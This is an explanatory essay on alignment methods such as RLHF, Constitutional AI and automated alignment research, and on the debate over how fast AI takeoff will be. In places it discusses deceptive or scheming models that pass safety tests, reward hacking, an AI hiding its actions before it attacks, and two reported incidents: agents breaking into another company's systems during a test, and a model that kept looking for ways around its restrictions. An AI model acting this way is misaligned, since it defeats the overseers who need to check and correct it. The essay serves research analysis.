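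Anthropic made a more direct argument for studying language models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote that anyone who can work on a problem directly needs a good excuse for not doing so. Alignment researchers used to have one, because there was no general, highly capable AI to study. They called an AI aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, but acknowledged that these terms are ambiguous and that the three qualities can conflict.

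The researchers trained seven models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. They first tried the simplest method they could think of, putting 14 invented conversations with a polite, accurate assistant in front of every request. Although none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing to do something harmful, the larger models did better with this prompt on questions about harm.

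The prompt made small models worse at writing programs but slightly improved the two largest. When the researchers gave the models toxic text to continue, the prompt reduced toxicity much more in models with about 12 billion parameters or more. As with chain-of-thought prompting, a lab that had tested only small models would have misjudged the method. Researchers may likewise misjudge the next model if they rely on results from today's largest.

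Askell and colleagues then compared two ways of training a model to recognise good answers. In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce good examples. In preference modelling, it sees a better and a worse answer, gives each a score r, and learns by reducing this loss:

loss = log(1 + e^(r_worse − r_better))

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the better answer scores two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

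| Type of task | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers vary in quality | Summarising an article, choosing the most sensible continuation of a story | Preference modelling did much better, and its advantage often grew with model size |
| Answers are right or wrong | Writing a program that passes its tests, judging whether an act is morally acceptable | The two methods did about equally well |

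The result was encouraging for methods based on human preferences, because much of what people want from an assistant is a matter of degree. Askell and colleagues also found that they could use fewer expensive human comparisons if they first trained the preference model on public data, such as votes on Stack Exchange answers. With only 500 comparisons for the final task, this extra training helped models with more than about a billion parameters but not smaller ones.

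Human evaluation gave a less encouraging result. Paid raters chatted with pairs of models and picked the better answers. Their ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of model size up to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed at 52 billion. The researchers thought the two largest models still differed in quality, but that the raters, who had brief instructions and a reason to hurry, could no longer tell them apart. Human evaluation had therefore begun to fail on models far below human ability in most respects, although better training and pay for the raters might have fixed the problem.

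### RLHF step by step

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. Given a question, for example, it might continue with more questions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

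1. The contractors wrote good responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learned to predict their preferences. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The model from the first step answered about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

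A contractor ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Ranking nine responses yields 36 comparisons, far more than asking about one pair at a time. The reward model gives every response a score, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that a contractor would prefer the first:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A lead of one point means a probability of 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%.

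To limit reward hacking in the third step, OpenAI subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model trained in the first step:

reward = r − β · log(π / π₁)

Here π is the probability the current model gives its response, π₁ is the probability the first-step model gives the same response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response 100 times as likely, the penalty is 4.6β, so the response needs a high enough score to offset it.

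The contractors preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of what to do. A good prompt could therefore bring out some of the same abilities without further training. On tasks that required using only the information in a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The first and third steps for the largest model took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, 1.8% of what GPT-3's original training had used.

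These comparisons measure how well InstructGPT satisfied OpenAI's contractors, but they don't show that it was safe. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions, and when told to write something toxic, it produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 did. It sometimes accepted false premises. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It also hedged too much on simple questions, which Ouyang and colleagues attributed partly to having told contractors to reward humility.

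InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French or answer questions about code, although its fine-tuning data contained very little of either. This was the most relevant finding for the resemblance assumption, because if training generalizes to tasks that nobody supervised, people don't need to supervise everything a model does. But the researchers had not measured this generalization systematically, and generalizing from English to French is different from generalizing from a weak model to a much stronger one.

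Ouyang and colleagues admitted that they were not facing "alignment problems that occur only when aligning superhuman systems" because they worked on current systems. They still thought the approach worthwhile because it showed them what worked, and because debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling would all use RLHF as a component.

### Replacing human labels on harm

RLHF depends on people to judge harm. Raters had rewarded an earlier Anthropic assistant for avoiding difficult subjects, so it often refused to discuss them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) kept human judgements of helpfulness but used a language model to judge harm. The only human input on harm was 16 written principles and a few worked examples.

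In the first stage, the researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it harmful requests. When they asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it named an app. They then told it to criticise its answer according to one of the principles and rewrite the answer. In the new version, the model called this an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers repeated the process four times for each request, choosing a principle at random each time, and trained another model on the rewritten answers.

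In the second stage, that model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a language model estimated which better satisfied a principle. Anthropic combined 182,831 of these AI judgements with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and trained a preference model on both. The rest of the procedure was the same as in RLHF.

Raters found the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels, and it was almost never evasive. Part of this advantage arose because Bai and colleagues had told these raters to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, whereas the raters whose labels trained the other models had no such instruction. The model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate, even when the rewritten answers were better. When trained for too long, the assistant began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for"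 to its answers, another case of Goodhart's law.

Bai and colleagues thought that AI supervision might work for more powerful systems, but the supervisor's capability would have to "scale proportionally with the capabilities of the actor", and the supervisor would have to stay aligned. Their experiments used supervisors and actors from the same series of models, which provides little evidence about what happens when the supervisor becomes less capable than the actor. They also warned that a method that needs fewer human labels makes it easier to deploy models that people have hardly observed.

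DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) introduced a chatbot called Sparrow. Its developers divided harmlessness into separate areas and relied on people as the judges. Sparrow could search Google and use a passage from the results to write its answer. Showing the passage to a rater makes a factual claim easier to check, though the passage itself may be wrong.

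### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Each of these methods is meant to reward the right behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), also from DeepMind, showed that this may not be enough, because a system can learn a goal that produces good results in training and then pursue it competently in new conditions where the results are bad. The paper gave examples from several kinds of deep-learning system and described hypothetical cases in which more capable systems could cause a catastrophe in this way.

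*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains the idea with a video game. An agent gets a reward only for collecting a coin, which is exactly what the designers want it to do. In training the coin is at the end of the level, and the agent learns to go there. If the designers then move the coin, the agent still runs skilfully to the end of the level.

An agent that fails in new situations because it lacks skill would probably do better with more capability. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that more capability can make things worse when the agent has the wrong goal, because it plans better ways to achieve that goal. Suppose two agents each pursue the wrong goal in 10% of new situations. If the weaker agent achieves its goal 40% of the time and the stronger one 95%, the weaker agent achieves a wrong goal in 4% of new situations and the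 stronger one in 9.5%.

| Outcome | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Achieves the right goal | 36% | 85.5% |
| Achieves the wrong goal | 4% | 9.5% |
| Achieves neither | 60% | 5% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would see great progress, even though the most worrying outcome had become more than twice as common. Smooth improvement in a model's average score therefore does not guarantee that the model is becoming safer.

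### OpenAI's plan to automate the research

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, was a plan for getting from InstructGPT to aligned AGI. It had three parts: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI, and training them to do alignment research.

The second part of OpenAI's approach was scalable oversight, which it wanted because RLHF works only if people can judge a model's outputs accurately. In one experiment, a model wrote criticisms of summaries, and people who read these criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. The criticisms also helped when people had deliberately written the summaries to be plausible but wrong.

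For the third pillar, OpenAI wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research better and faster than people. That system would help to align its successors, while human researchers spent more and more of their time reviewing its work. OpenAI thought it could probably build such a system "even without fundamentally new alignment ideas". It argued that judging alignment research is much easier than producing it, that the system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, and that language models already contained a lot of information about human values. It added that language models "aren't independent agents" and could do the research without unrestricted internet access.

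OpenAI's list of limitations includes the clearest statement of the continuity assumption in any of these documents. OpenAI acknowledged that aligning AGI would probably involve very different problems from aligning current systems. "We expect the transition to be somewhat continuous," it wrote, but if there were "major discontinuities or paradigm shifts", most lessons from models like InstructGPT "might not be directly useful". This caveat covers both the possibility that progress will be discontinuous and the possibility that a paradigm shift will produce systems unlike current ones. OpenAI did not explain why it expected the transition to be somewhat continuous.

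Another limitation was that the least capable model able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use. The plan needed a gap between usefulness and danger, and increases in capability small enough to produce models within that gap. Suppose a model can help once it scores 60 on some scale of capability, and a misaligned model is too dangerous at 80. A lab whose models score 50, 60, 70 and 80 gets two useful assistants before it reaches the danger, while a lab that goes straight from 50 to 80 gets none. If the danger starts at 55, smaller steps won't help either lab.

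In a March 2022 essay quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, Leike had also raised the concern that a system able to do alignment research might closely resemble one that speeds up AI progress even more, because the two kinds of research involve much of the same work. If alignment needs ten more years of research and dangerous AI needs eight, an assistant that doubles the speed of both cuts these to five and four years. Dangerous AI still arrives when only 80% of the alignment research is done. The assistant helps only if it speeds up alignment more than everything else, or if developers choose to use it that way.

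### What each document assumed

| Document | Resemblance assumption | Continuity assumption | Effect of a large jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment of Language Agents* | Expected capable language agents fairly soon, citing recent progress | Not argued for | Its definition of deception would still apply, but people would have less time to correct an agent |
| *A General Language Assistant* | Implied, because language models were already general | Not argued for; its authors shared the worry that advanced AI would be qualitatively different | The trends across model sizes might end |
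| InstructGPT paper | Sought methods that would also work on future systems, and cited carry-over to new tasks | Not argued for | Feedback from current models would be less informative |
| OpenAI's August 2022 plan | Stated as an expectation, without reasons | Stated as an expectation, without reasons | Most lessons might not be directly useful, by OpenAI's own account |
| *Constitutional AI* | Implied | Replaced by a condition that supervisors keep pace with the models they supervise | The supervisor might be too weak |
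| *Goal Misgeneralization* | Reasoned from current deep-learning systems to more capable ones | Not needed | The warning would still apply |

The labs were more candid about what could go wrong with their methods than about why they expected progress to be gradual. Anthropic relied least on the assumption of gradual progress, because it presented its work as a first baseline and wanted to find out how well the methods worked as models grew. OpenAI relied on it most, because its plan required each AI system that did alignment research to be good enough to help align the next.

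### Tests that a deceptive model can pass

Like Amodei's loop of testing and correction, this whole approach may stop working once models can deceive their testers. Until then, every test could give an accurate result, and the method would look better with each new model. Soares's "sharp left turn" of 2022 is one version of this objection.

How much a passed safety test lowers the chance that a model is deceptive depends on how often a deceptive model would pass. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is secretly working against its developers, and that an honest model always passes. If a deceptive model would fail 90% of the time, a pass reduces the chance that the model is deceptive to 1.1%. If a deceptive model is skilled enough to pass every time, the chance remains 10%. The developers see the same result on the same test in both cases, and may not know which case they are in.

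Askell and colleagues took seriously the concern that alignment methods could fail while appearing to succeed. They wanted to align current models first, then study whether the methods scaled and have people try to break them. If the work kept failing, they would at least have identified the hardest problems and would have a good argument for more caution about building larger models. This reply is convincing for failures that researchers can see, but it does less to address the hidden failures that prompted the concern.

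OpenAI's experiment with misleading summaries partly shows how to study deception before a deceptive model exists. Researchers can ask people to play the model's part and measure how well an overseer detects the deception, but this tests the overseer only against deceivers about as clever as the people they hire.

There was also evidence that fairly weak systems can show some kinds of deception. Kenton and colleagues cited a 2017 negotiation agent that had learned to deceive by playing against itself, without being designed to. Researchers could study that behaviour because the agent did not try to hide it from them. Hiding deception from developers is harder, and a method that stops an agent from lying in negotiations may not stop it from deceiving its developers.

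### Automated alignment research by 2026

In 2023 OpenAI made the third pillar an explicit goal. It set out to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use large amounts of compute to scale up its work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) analysed plans of this kind, including Leike's, as a sequence of AI agents in which copies of each agent work with human researchers on how to align the next one. They also have to estimate the probability that the next agent is not scheming, meaning that it is not secretly pursuing its own goals.

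Such a plan requires that the first agent is not scheming. Like amplification, it also requires the developer to keep the capability gap small at every stage.

The probability estimates would be very hard to check. Suppose an assessment gives every new agent a 99% chance of being safe, but the true figure is 95%. Ten successive agents would still all be safe about 60% of the time. A lab would need many more generations to notice the error, and it would also need to know for certain which agents had been scheming.

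Automated research already works quite well on narrower problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports on agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 that each tried to train away one known fault, such as deception, flattery or compliance with jailbreaks. The results suggested these agents might not need guidance from experienced human researchers. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 did the same job on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model came close to the released model's alignment scores with about 2,400 training examples, a hundredth to a thousandth as many as published training methods for open models use. The trial covered only ten faults, and the paper cautions that its result does not directly apply to alignment in general.

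*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) is less optimistic about leaving people out. It studied agents that create new benchmarks and found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. The two papers are compatible, because designing a benchmark requires deciding what is worth scoring, whereas a known fault already gives an agent a score to improve. *Aligning Autoresearch* also introduced HackBench, which tests whether research agents can locate reward hacking, and current agents did not do this well enough. This weakness matters more for OpenAI's plan, since an automated researcher that can't find cheating in an experiment may pass on a false result to the people reviewing its work.

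Several ideas from 2021 and 2022 are still used in modified forms. *Aligning Autoresearch* trains agents by reinforcement learning against written criteria that match the views of human experts, an approach similar to Anthropic's use of written principles. It also uses simulated people for some of the feedback that InstructGPT got from humans. OpenAI's description of language models as something other than independent agents now looks wrong, since by July 2026 its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. An automated alignment researcher now has to be a capable agent, so developers have to trust it with many of the abilities that make a misaligned system dangerous.

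## The arguments over gradual arrival and the labs' use of them

OpenAI's August 2022 plan expected the transition to AGI to be "somewhat continuous" but gave no reasons. Christiano had made the best-known case for that view in a February 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". He worked at OpenAI at the time but published the essay on his own website. The transcript of a debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) reproduces many of the essay's main passages, along with Yudkowsky's section-by-section reply.

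### Why a slightly worse version should come first

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That system would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the stronger one would. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that weaker ones had already changed enormously. That is why he measured takeoff by whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year.

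He also made an economic argument. If a project can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could almost certainly have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that would "merely radically transform the world", and made enormous profits in the meantime. The argument works only if half the money buys a substantial part of the effect, and his critics deny that it does.

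Human evolution looks like a counterexample to gradual progress. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but only humans build power stations. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities, whereas AI developers want useful systems and would look for such changes from the start. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that designs better and better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales leap from almost nothing to millions. A company that cared about profit would have done so sooner.

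Christiano was far from certain that progress would be gradual. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception in the history of technology, and he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A lab that accepted his estimate would also need a plan for a fast takeoff.

### How often technologies have jumped

The research group AI Impacts tried to find out how unusual a sudden jump in progress would be. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it expanded until 2020, the group collected inventions that might have caused such jumps, chose a measure for each and gathered historical data. It then measured any jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to reach the same level.

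In the group's example, a quantity stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump counts as 95 years of progress. The group called a jump large if it counted as at least 100 years, and robust if the new point clearly fell outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

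*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, caused by 63 events. Ten of these events caused jumps that were both large and robust, and the paper looked for the reasons behind these jumps. The table lists six of the ten events.

| Event | What jumped | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Paris Gun, First World War | Height reached by a man-made object | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians and accepted an inaccurate gun with a small shell. |
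| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | Aircraft had been getting faster for years but could not fly far enough. |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | The crossing was unusually valuable, and engineers had a new theory of bridge design. |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | Physicists had found a new source of energy, and governments paid for a huge project. |
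| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | A ballistic missile has to travel very fast to go that far. |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | Researchers had just discovered a new class of materials. |

The other four were the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship *Great Eastern* and the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic.

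Aircraft speed had improved gradually, but this did not affect the transatlantic record until aircraft could fly about 1,600 miles. Grace pointed out that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the missile's jump too. An AI developer may likewise foresee a sudden gain if it tracks whatever limits its models, as well as the final result.

The study found no comparable jump in AI. AlexNet, a neural network that did unusually well in an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out. But Grace concluded that jumps in technology were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

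Her figures support very different forecasts. Large, robust jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, which implies a 2% chance over 20 years. They also made up 1.4% of new data points, which implies about a 25% chance over 20 new records. AI developers set records several times a year, so the higher figure may be more relevant to AI. The researchers chose trends that they thought might contain jumps, so neither figure is a proper estimate for AI, and AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper limit for similar technologies.

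### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

Yudkowsky agreed that every powerful technology has precursors, but he thought the precursors might come very shortly before it and achieve very little. For example, an hour before physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor, they had a reactor that was almost critical.

Yudkowsky used a nuclear chain reaction to illustrate how AI that is mediocre at improving itself might differ from AI that is slightly better at it. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the last, and he compared k values of 0.999 and 1.001. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons would shrink to about 45 at the first value but grow to about 22 billion at the second.

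He focused on Christiano's second step, arguing that a precursor might contain 95% of the technology without having even 10% of the effect. No cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions launched a year before it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added little to existing AI techniques but far outperformed the trend. A small gain in ability could also produce a large change in behaviour, since an AI able to hide 95% of its actions would wait, while one able to hide all of them might attack.

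The table summarises other parts of the exchange.

| Question | Christiano, 2018 | Yudkowsky, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Does AGI need a secret ingredient? | Past progress in AI has depended little on single insights. | The first aeroplanes and nuclear weapons depended on getting several things right at once. |
| Will general intelligence appear suddenly? | Designers will want generality early, so the first general systems will be weak. | That is plausible, but someone could give a weak general system 100 times as much computation. |
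| Will companies take years to adopt AI? | Systems of intermediate power will take an intermediate time to deploy. | Regulation causes much of the delay, and better technology does not remove it. |
| Will AI improve itself suddenly? | AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come first. | It may come only a month or an hour earlier. |

Yudkowsky therefore expected the world economy to keep growing normally until AI killed everyone, in which case Christiano's measure would give no warning. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also objects to measuring takeoff by economic output. A reader of that essay suggested watching the share prices of companies such as Google instead, since investors might anticipate the profits.

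Yudkowsky also complained that Christiano found a possible weakness in each argument for a jump and then returned to smooth progress as the default, without giving evidence for it. AI Impacts supplied some of the missing evidence, but mostly about technical performance, such as speed and height. Yudkowsky's main claim was about how technology translates into effects on the world, which a smooth technical trend does not settle. Nuclear weapons illustrate the difference in reverse. AI Impacts found that they brought an enormous jump in explosive power for a given weight, but no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

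Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view was hard to test because it predicted business as usual until the end. He asked for forecasts on which they disagreed, and one was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025, which counts somewhat in Yudkowsky's favour. But the result concerns how quickly one ability improved, and progress can be much faster than expected without a sudden jump.

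### The sharp left turn

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a list of more than forty reasons to expect disaster. Several concern the limits of learning from weaker systems. He argued that researchers have to succeed on their first attempt with a system that could kill them, and that some problems appear only in systems above a certain level of ability. He also argued that a rapid gain in ability could simultaneously break many of the conditions that had kept earlier systems safe.

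Soares developed this last point that summer. He expected that an AI's abilities would begin generalising to many new fields at once but its good behaviour would not, and he called this event a "sharp left turn". Experience can correct an AI's false beliefs but, as Steinhardt had observed in 2015, it may never correct the wrong values.

The sharp left turn could happen even if capability rose smoothly with inputs. If an AI's abilities generalise during a tenfold increase in computation, and a lab's next model uses ten times as much computation as its last, the lab will have no model in between to study.

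One reply to Soares is that alignment sometimes generalises too, as it did when InstructGPT followed instructions in French. Another is that developers, unlike evolution, can watch a system change and retrain it, as OpenAI did in 2026 with the long-running model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions. Greater ability had undermined behaviour that seemed reliable, much as Soares feared, but OpenAI noticed. The case supports the second reply for models that are bad at hiding what they do, while Soares was worried about models that would be good at it.

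### What DeepMind's alignment researchers thought

In August 2022 eight of the about 20 to 25 people working on alignment at DeepMind published their reactions to Yudkowsky's list. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* records how far they agreed with each argument, without giving their names. The eight stressed that they spoke for themselves and not for the company.

They objected to Yudkowsky's idea of a "pivotal act", in which the first group to build AGI uses it to take some drastic step that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. They also disagreed with him on questions such as whether capabilities would increase smoothly, whether developers would know how capable their models were, and whether people could cooperate without new technology from an AGI. The survey's organiser later guessed, without repeating the survey, that the team's views had stayed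 much the same or moved slightly further from Yudkowsky's.

The survey covered a few researchers, who may have volunteered because the arguments interested them. It still shows that people inside a leading lab saw smooth progress as disputed in 2022, when the labs' published plans hardly discussed it.

### How the arguments reached the labs' plans

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out too early to use Christiano's essay or the finished AI Impacts study. OpenAI published its Charter two months after the essay, while Christiano was on its staff, but the Charter contains no argument about takeoff. Neither do OpenAI's GPT-2 announcements of 2019. In February 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic defended a kind of smooth progress, but they relied on scaling laws.

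The arguments may still have influenced these plans through conversation. Christiano wrote papers with Amodei, Irving and other researchers at the labs. Outsiders cannot tell without internal records how much his colleagues relied on his case for gradual progress and how much they simply shared his expectations.

Altman gave a partial explanation in his February 2023 essay. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and takeoff to be slow. He thought an early arrival would make slow takeoff more likely because there would be less spare computing power for a sudden advance.

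In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, outsiders try to reconstruct the strongest version of this case. They argue that slow, continuous takeoff is safer, that it is more likely if AGI comes soon, and that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. They find the case stronger than they expected, and think critics are unlikely to persuade OpenAI otherwise without understanding its reasoning.

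The point about computing power depends on what would happen to hardware if developers waited. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that computation per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and investment in hardware about 2.5-fold. If both trends continued through a three-year pause in training larger models, the next model could use about 53 times as much computation as the last, or only 3.4 times as much if investment stopped growing. Companies now buy so much hardware largely because AI has succeeded, so starting early helps to build up the stock of hardware it is supposed to limit.

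### DeepMind's four claims

OpenAI said in March 2025 that it viewed progress as continuous. A month later, Shah and colleagues named DeepMind's view "approximate continuity" and argued for it in a section that cites both Christiano and Grace. They assume only that general capability will not jump relative to inputs. They think that if AI went in a single step from current chatbots to a system that could replace all human work, some major problem would very probably take them by surprise.

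They can tolerate smaller surprises if these are infrequent and affect only narrow abilities. A single surprise also must not take a model from complete failure to reliable success, because the harms they worry about most require the model to carry out complicated plans.

That condition may be too lenient for tasks that a model can attempt repeatedly. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A jump from 0% to 30% could therefore be dangerous in computer attacks where failed attempts have no consequences and success is easy to recognise.

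Shah and colleagues defend the assumption with four claims.

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| Large jumps are rare where many people are working hard to improve something. | AI Impacts' historical study, and an argument about how research divides into smaller problems |
| General AI capability tends not to jump. | Studies that predict average scores across many tests |
| Jumps on narrow tasks are fairly rare, and almost never go from chance to above 90% in one increase in scale. | A search of the research on emergent abilities |
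| The mechanisms people have proposed for future jumps are unlikely to produce them. | Reviews of the arguments by Christiano and Grace |

The historical claim rests on a sensible mechanism. When thousands of researchers work on different parts of a problem, a breakthrough in one part usually leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the parts can substitute for one another, their successes and failures tend to average out. But Grace listed as an open question whether trends jump less when people put more effort into improving them. Her data offer some indirect support. Trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while other trends averaged 0.7. Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for the claim because they came from one of the most concentrated research efforts in history.

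The claim about general capability has better evidence. One study cited by the paper predicted the average result on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computation. Another found that a single underlying factor explained much of the variation across eight tests and rose smoothly over a 100,000-fold range of computation. A third, less precise study predicted scores on collections of tests over a tenfold increase in computation with errors of up to 20 points, so a model forecast to score 60% might score 40% or 80%. Such an error doesn't necessarily mean that ability jumped sharply, but a safety team could still face a rather different level of ability from the one it prepared for.

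Shah and colleagues found only a few jumps from chance to above 90% on narrow tasks. Their examples are GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on hindsight neglect. Each jump came with a roughly tenfold or larger increase in training computation, so models of intermediate size might have revealed the change earlier. They also concede much of Wei's reply to Schaeffer, that the measure on which an ability jumps is often the one that matters.

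A further concession is that outsiders may find a way, after release, to get much more from a model through its API. Every user could then suddenly gain abilities that nobody has tested for safety, at a time the developer did not choose.

### Feedback that counts as an input

The claim about mechanisms partly avoids the dispute with Yudkowsky. He expected AI systems to speed up their own development until progress became explosive. Shah and colleagues accept that this could happen very quickly in calendar time, but they count research done by AI as an input. If a million copies of a model did a century's research in a week, a century's progress in that week would be on trend.

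People would still have only a week to respond. The paper's answer is that AI systems will have to do much of the safety work as well, so that preparation speeds up along with progress. This works only if developers assign enough AI labour to safety and can trust its output.

In Tom Davidson's model of takeoff, as Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes it, early AI systems speed up research a little and later ones do most of it, so the final stages take much less time than a naive forecast would suggest. Shah and colleagues report Davidson's median estimate of three years between AI that could do 20% of human cognitive work and AI that could do nearly all of it. Effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, would grow about 10,000-fold over that period. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it now grows about tenfold a year, a rate at which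 the same increase would take four years. Even smooth progress could therefore leave governments less time than it takes to pass many laws.

### Measured progress since 2022

Developers now rarely publish how much computation and research effort go into their leading models, so most measurements of progress plot ability against dates. DeepMind made no assumption about how ability would change over time.

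Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into a single Capabilities Index.

| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. Its September 2026 figures show a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress in general capability thus sped up once and then held steady, with no large jump. This is good evidence that progress was continuous over calendar time, at least in what the tests cover, but weaker evidence that it was continuous relative to inputs. Developers may have increased their inputs faster after 2024, or each increase may have produced more capability, and we can't tell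 which from dates alone.

The index also shows why AI Impacts' base rates should give a lab little reassurance. If OpenAI had gone from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra in a single step, the score would have jumped by about 41 points, which is under three years of progress at the recent rate and about five at the rate before April 2024. AI Impacts counted only jumps of ten years or more, so it would not have counted this one, even though the step would be far too large for a lab that wants to learn from each model before building the next.

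METR measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. These rates amount to 17-fold and roughly threefold growth per year. Later estimates by other groups give a doubling time of about four months. By May 2026 the best models had reached the limit of METR's tasks, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. A jump in ability beyond that point could go unnoticed for lack of suitable tests, just as models are becoming able to do days of work without supervision.

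Progress on particular abilities has been less regular. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported progress on its cyber tasks above the earlier trend. Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to figure out how unfamiliar environments work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of about 0.5% in March 2026, 30% in July and 63% in September. The Capabilities Index rose at its usual rate over the same year, so a developer that watched only the index would have had no reason to expect this jump.

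The September result also illustrates DeepMind's concern about techniques applied after training. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's context, a difference that came entirely from how people ran the model.

Claims that AI is speeding up AI research concern the inputs to AI progress. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. In an independent test, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Any large and growing contribution by AI to useful research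 has yet to appear in Epoch's index, whose pace has hardly changed for two years.

World output has not doubled within one year or within four since Christiano wrote his essay, so his forecast remains untested. Someone who expects slow takeoff should expect AI to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, and AI revenue in 2026 is a small fraction of that. Yudkowsky expected the economy to look normal until very late, so the ordinary growth to date fits his view as well as Christiano's.
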